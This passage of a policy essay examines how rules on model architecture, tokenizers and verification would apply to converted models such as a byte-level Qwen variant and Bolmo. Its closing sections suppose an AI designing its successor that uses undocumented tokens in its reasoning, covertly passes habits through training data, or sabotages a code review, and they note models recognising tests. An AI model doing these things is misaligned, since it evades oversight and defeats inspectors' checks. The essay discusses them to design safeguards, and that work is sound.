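A second European rule determines who is responsible for a modified model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a third is at least 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Zhang and colleagues used about 500 times less to convert it. By this measure their version is a minor modification, despite its new vocabulary and much slower output.

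The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition (2024) requires developers to release the code used to train and run a system if they call it open source. Its examples of such code include tokenizers and model architecture, which are separate items under one requirement, as in the MIRI draft. This suits the definition's purpose, because a model's users need both.

### Five changes under three kinds of rule

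A rule for future models could require them to keep a fixed architecture, limit them to a list of approved techniques, or allow any change but require new tests when the change might affect behaviour. The table shows how each kind of rule would treat the main changes. In the second column, "code" means a rule that freezes the definitions of the layers, and "shapes" means a rule that freezes the size of every matrix.

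| Change | Fixed architecture | Approved techniques | New tests after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary expansion | Code: allowed. Shapes: allowed only if spare rows suffice | Allowed if the list names the algorithm, not one vocabulary | Test the new language, and refusals in the old ones |
| Tokenizer replacement | Code: allowed. Shapes: allowed if the new vocabulary has the old size | The same, but the method of retraining may need its own entry | Test everything again, since most text now arrives in different pieces |
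| Image codes | Code: allowed if the layers stay the same, as in AnyGPT. Shapes: not allowed without enough spare rows | The image tokenizer needs an entry | Test refusals of harmful images as well as text |
| Flat bytes | Code: allowed. Shapes: not allowed | Allowed if bytes are on the list; additions such as hash tables need entries | Test everything again, including languages absent from the retraining data |
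| Hierarchical bytes | Not allowed | The encoder, the boundary rule and the decoder need entries | Test everything again, and at each patch length |

Whether a rule permits a flat byte model can depend on details unrelated to the tokenizer. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes experiments that ran bytes through the standard Llama 3 architecture, and a rule on layer code would allow these experiments. Some layers in Wang and colleagues' models blend each position with its nearest predecessors, and for their byte models they widened this window from 4 positions to 16. A rule that froze such settings would forbid their byte models even if it permitted bytes.

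Whether the architecture stays fixed is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. A rule against changing the layer code would forbid Bolmo, although it still works much like Olmo 3. The same rule would allow the byte version of Qwen3.8-27B, although its old weights barely worked before retraining. A rule against changing the matrix shapes would forbid both models. But it would also forbid adding 1,000 words in a new language to the vocabulary, while allowing a developer to replace the whole tokenizer with one of the same vocabulary size.

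A list of techniques can be more exact, but someone has to keep it up to date. Minixhofer and colleagues published Bolmo in December 2025, a month after the MIRI draft appeared. A whitelist written in November could have included H-Net's method of placing boundaries but not Bolmo's version, which reads one byte ahead. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could veto a new entry.

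Tests after a change come closest to measuring what regulators care about, and they remove the need to decide whether the change was one of architecture. But somebody has to choose the tests, and the ones researchers usually run after a tokenizer change don't cover refusals. Article XIII of the MIRI draft has a testing rule, but it applies to models from declared training, and developers must declare training only above 10²² FLOP. The rule is mainly meant to check whether the compute limits are still low enough, and a model that had become less safe without becoming more capable would give no reason to change them.

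### Should a rule cover tokenizers at all?

A rule that ignored tokenizers would allow some capability gains from changing them. This is a fairly weak reason to cover tokenizers, because the gains on ordinary tests are usually small, and a developer can often get larger gains in particular skills from further training.

If a rule limits "the model" but exempts "preprocessing", a developer could put a network of many billions of parameters in front of an approved model and call it a tokenizer. Some systems already use learned networks outside the main model, such as the Byte Latent Transformer's boundary network and Emu3.5's image tokenizer. Counting every learned network as part of the model would close this gap and still exempt BPE, which isn't a neural network.

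A rule may also use tokens as its unit of measurement, in which case the tokenizer affects whether a developer complies. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an agreement might allow no more than 5% of training data to be "coding tokens", to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Imagine 100 gigabytes of training text, of which 6 are code. With a tokenizer that averages four bytes per token on everything, code makes up 6% of the tokens, which is too much. If the developer adds entries for common phrases in code, so that code averages six bytes per token, the data now contain 1 billion code tokens and 23.5 billion others:

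1 / (1 + 23.5) ≈ 4.1%

The developer now complies with the limit without having removed a single line of code. Measuring the share in bytes would prevent this.

Freezing tokenizers would do the most harm to people whose languages they handle badly. Someone who writes to Mistral Nemo in Odia, for example, pays for more computation and fits less text into the context window. A freeze would make this permanent, or at least make every improvement depend on an exemption. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for activities that its Director-General considers safe, subject to the same two vetoes. It mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but not languages.

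One practical benefit of freezing the tokenizer is that watermark detectors, lists of refusal tokens and other tools tied to the vocabulary keep working. Developers can get most of that benefit by rebuilding and testing the tools after each change. Requiring them to report a new tokenizer and repeat the safety tests would therefore deal with most of the risk while still letting them improve coverage of Odia.

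### AI systems that design their successors

The argument becomes more pressing if the developer is an AI system. Scher expects AI to do a large share, and possibly all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. One possible safeguard is to let such a system design its successor only within a fixed architecture, so that people can still apply what they know about the old model to the new one.

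If "architecture" means the layer code, this safeguard would still let the system choose its successor's number of layers, vocabulary, training data and training method. The system could switch its successor to bytes or add image codes. Freezing the matrix shapes as well would fix the number of layers, but the system could still replace every entry of the vocabulary.

It could also add tokens that, like existing image codes, stand for no text. Qwen3.8-27B's spare rows could hold them without changing any matrix. If a successor learned to use such tokens in its reasoning, people reading that reasoning would find symbols with no published meaning. None of the conversions described here did this. Fixing the architecture would not prevent it, but a rule on the vocabulary could, by requiring every entry to correspond to text, a known code for images or sound, or a documented marker.

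A model can also shape its successor through training data. In the byte conversion, the original Qwen3.8-27B generated nearly half of the bytes that its successor was trained to predict. An AI system could deliberately pass on a habit in the same way, and inspecting the architecture and tokenizer would not reveal it. Scher proposes rules for this case too, such as limits on how much AI-generated text may be used for training or which models may generate it.

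A fixed architecture would still rule out changes such as new kinds of layers and memory. But it would not keep a successor's behaviour close to its predecessor's, so the overseers would need to test the successor as if it were a new model.

### What code review could detect

All these rules depend on someone noticing the change. Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, and three of them could reveal a new tokenizer.

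In the first, an AI system reads all the code at organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors. It could report only its conclusion, for instance that some code implements a new training algorithm, so that human inspectors never see trade secrets. The system would easily find Bolmo's encoder, boundary predictor and decoder, because they are new code.

The Qwen conversion would be easier to miss. Apart from the weights, it changed only the vocabulary size and the contents of the tokenizer files, which are data rather than code. A useful review would have to include those files.

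Special tokens and conversation templates take little effort to compare. Zhang and colleagues checked their special tokens one by one against a table. For the conversation template, they compared fingerprints, which are short numbers that change if any character in the file changes. They warn of two errors that are easy to overlook. The configuration file can keep the old integers for image tokens, and newer versions of Hugging Face's software can put the special tokens in a different order. Inspectors who ran the same checks would therefore also find some unintended changes.

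The second method examines training runs on monitored chips for new techniques. The developer submits all the code, and the reviewer checks whether every relevant algorithm was already known before the restrictions. A conversion to bytes would probably pass, since ByT5 used bytes in 2021, but a new way of placing patch boundaries would not. This review is most useful against a developer who finds a better tokenizer on hidden chips and then wants to train a large model with it, because a large run needs the monitored chips and the developer has to submit the tokenizer for review.

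The third method is to look for unexplained gains in ability. If a model improves although its developer reports no new methods and no extra compute, somebody may have broken the rules. Scher considers such results a reason to investigate further but not proof, partly because researchers can't predict well how a given change affects a model's abilities, and partly because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. This method is especially weak for tokenizers. The Qwen conversion brought few clear gains apart from spelling, so a search for gains would hardly have revealed that the vocabulary was gone.

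None of the three methods covers a small group with its own chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP. The Qwen conversion was on the same scale. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size, and he puts more hope in whistleblowers and intelligence services for detecting covert projects.

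Reviewing research with AI is harder when AI also does the research. Scher notes that the reviewing system must be competent, resist manipulation and not sabotage the review. If the reviewer is a copy of the system that designed the successor, a problem in one is likely to be present in the other. Inspectors would therefore do better to use a different model, along with simple checks that need no AI, such as comparing tokenizer files.
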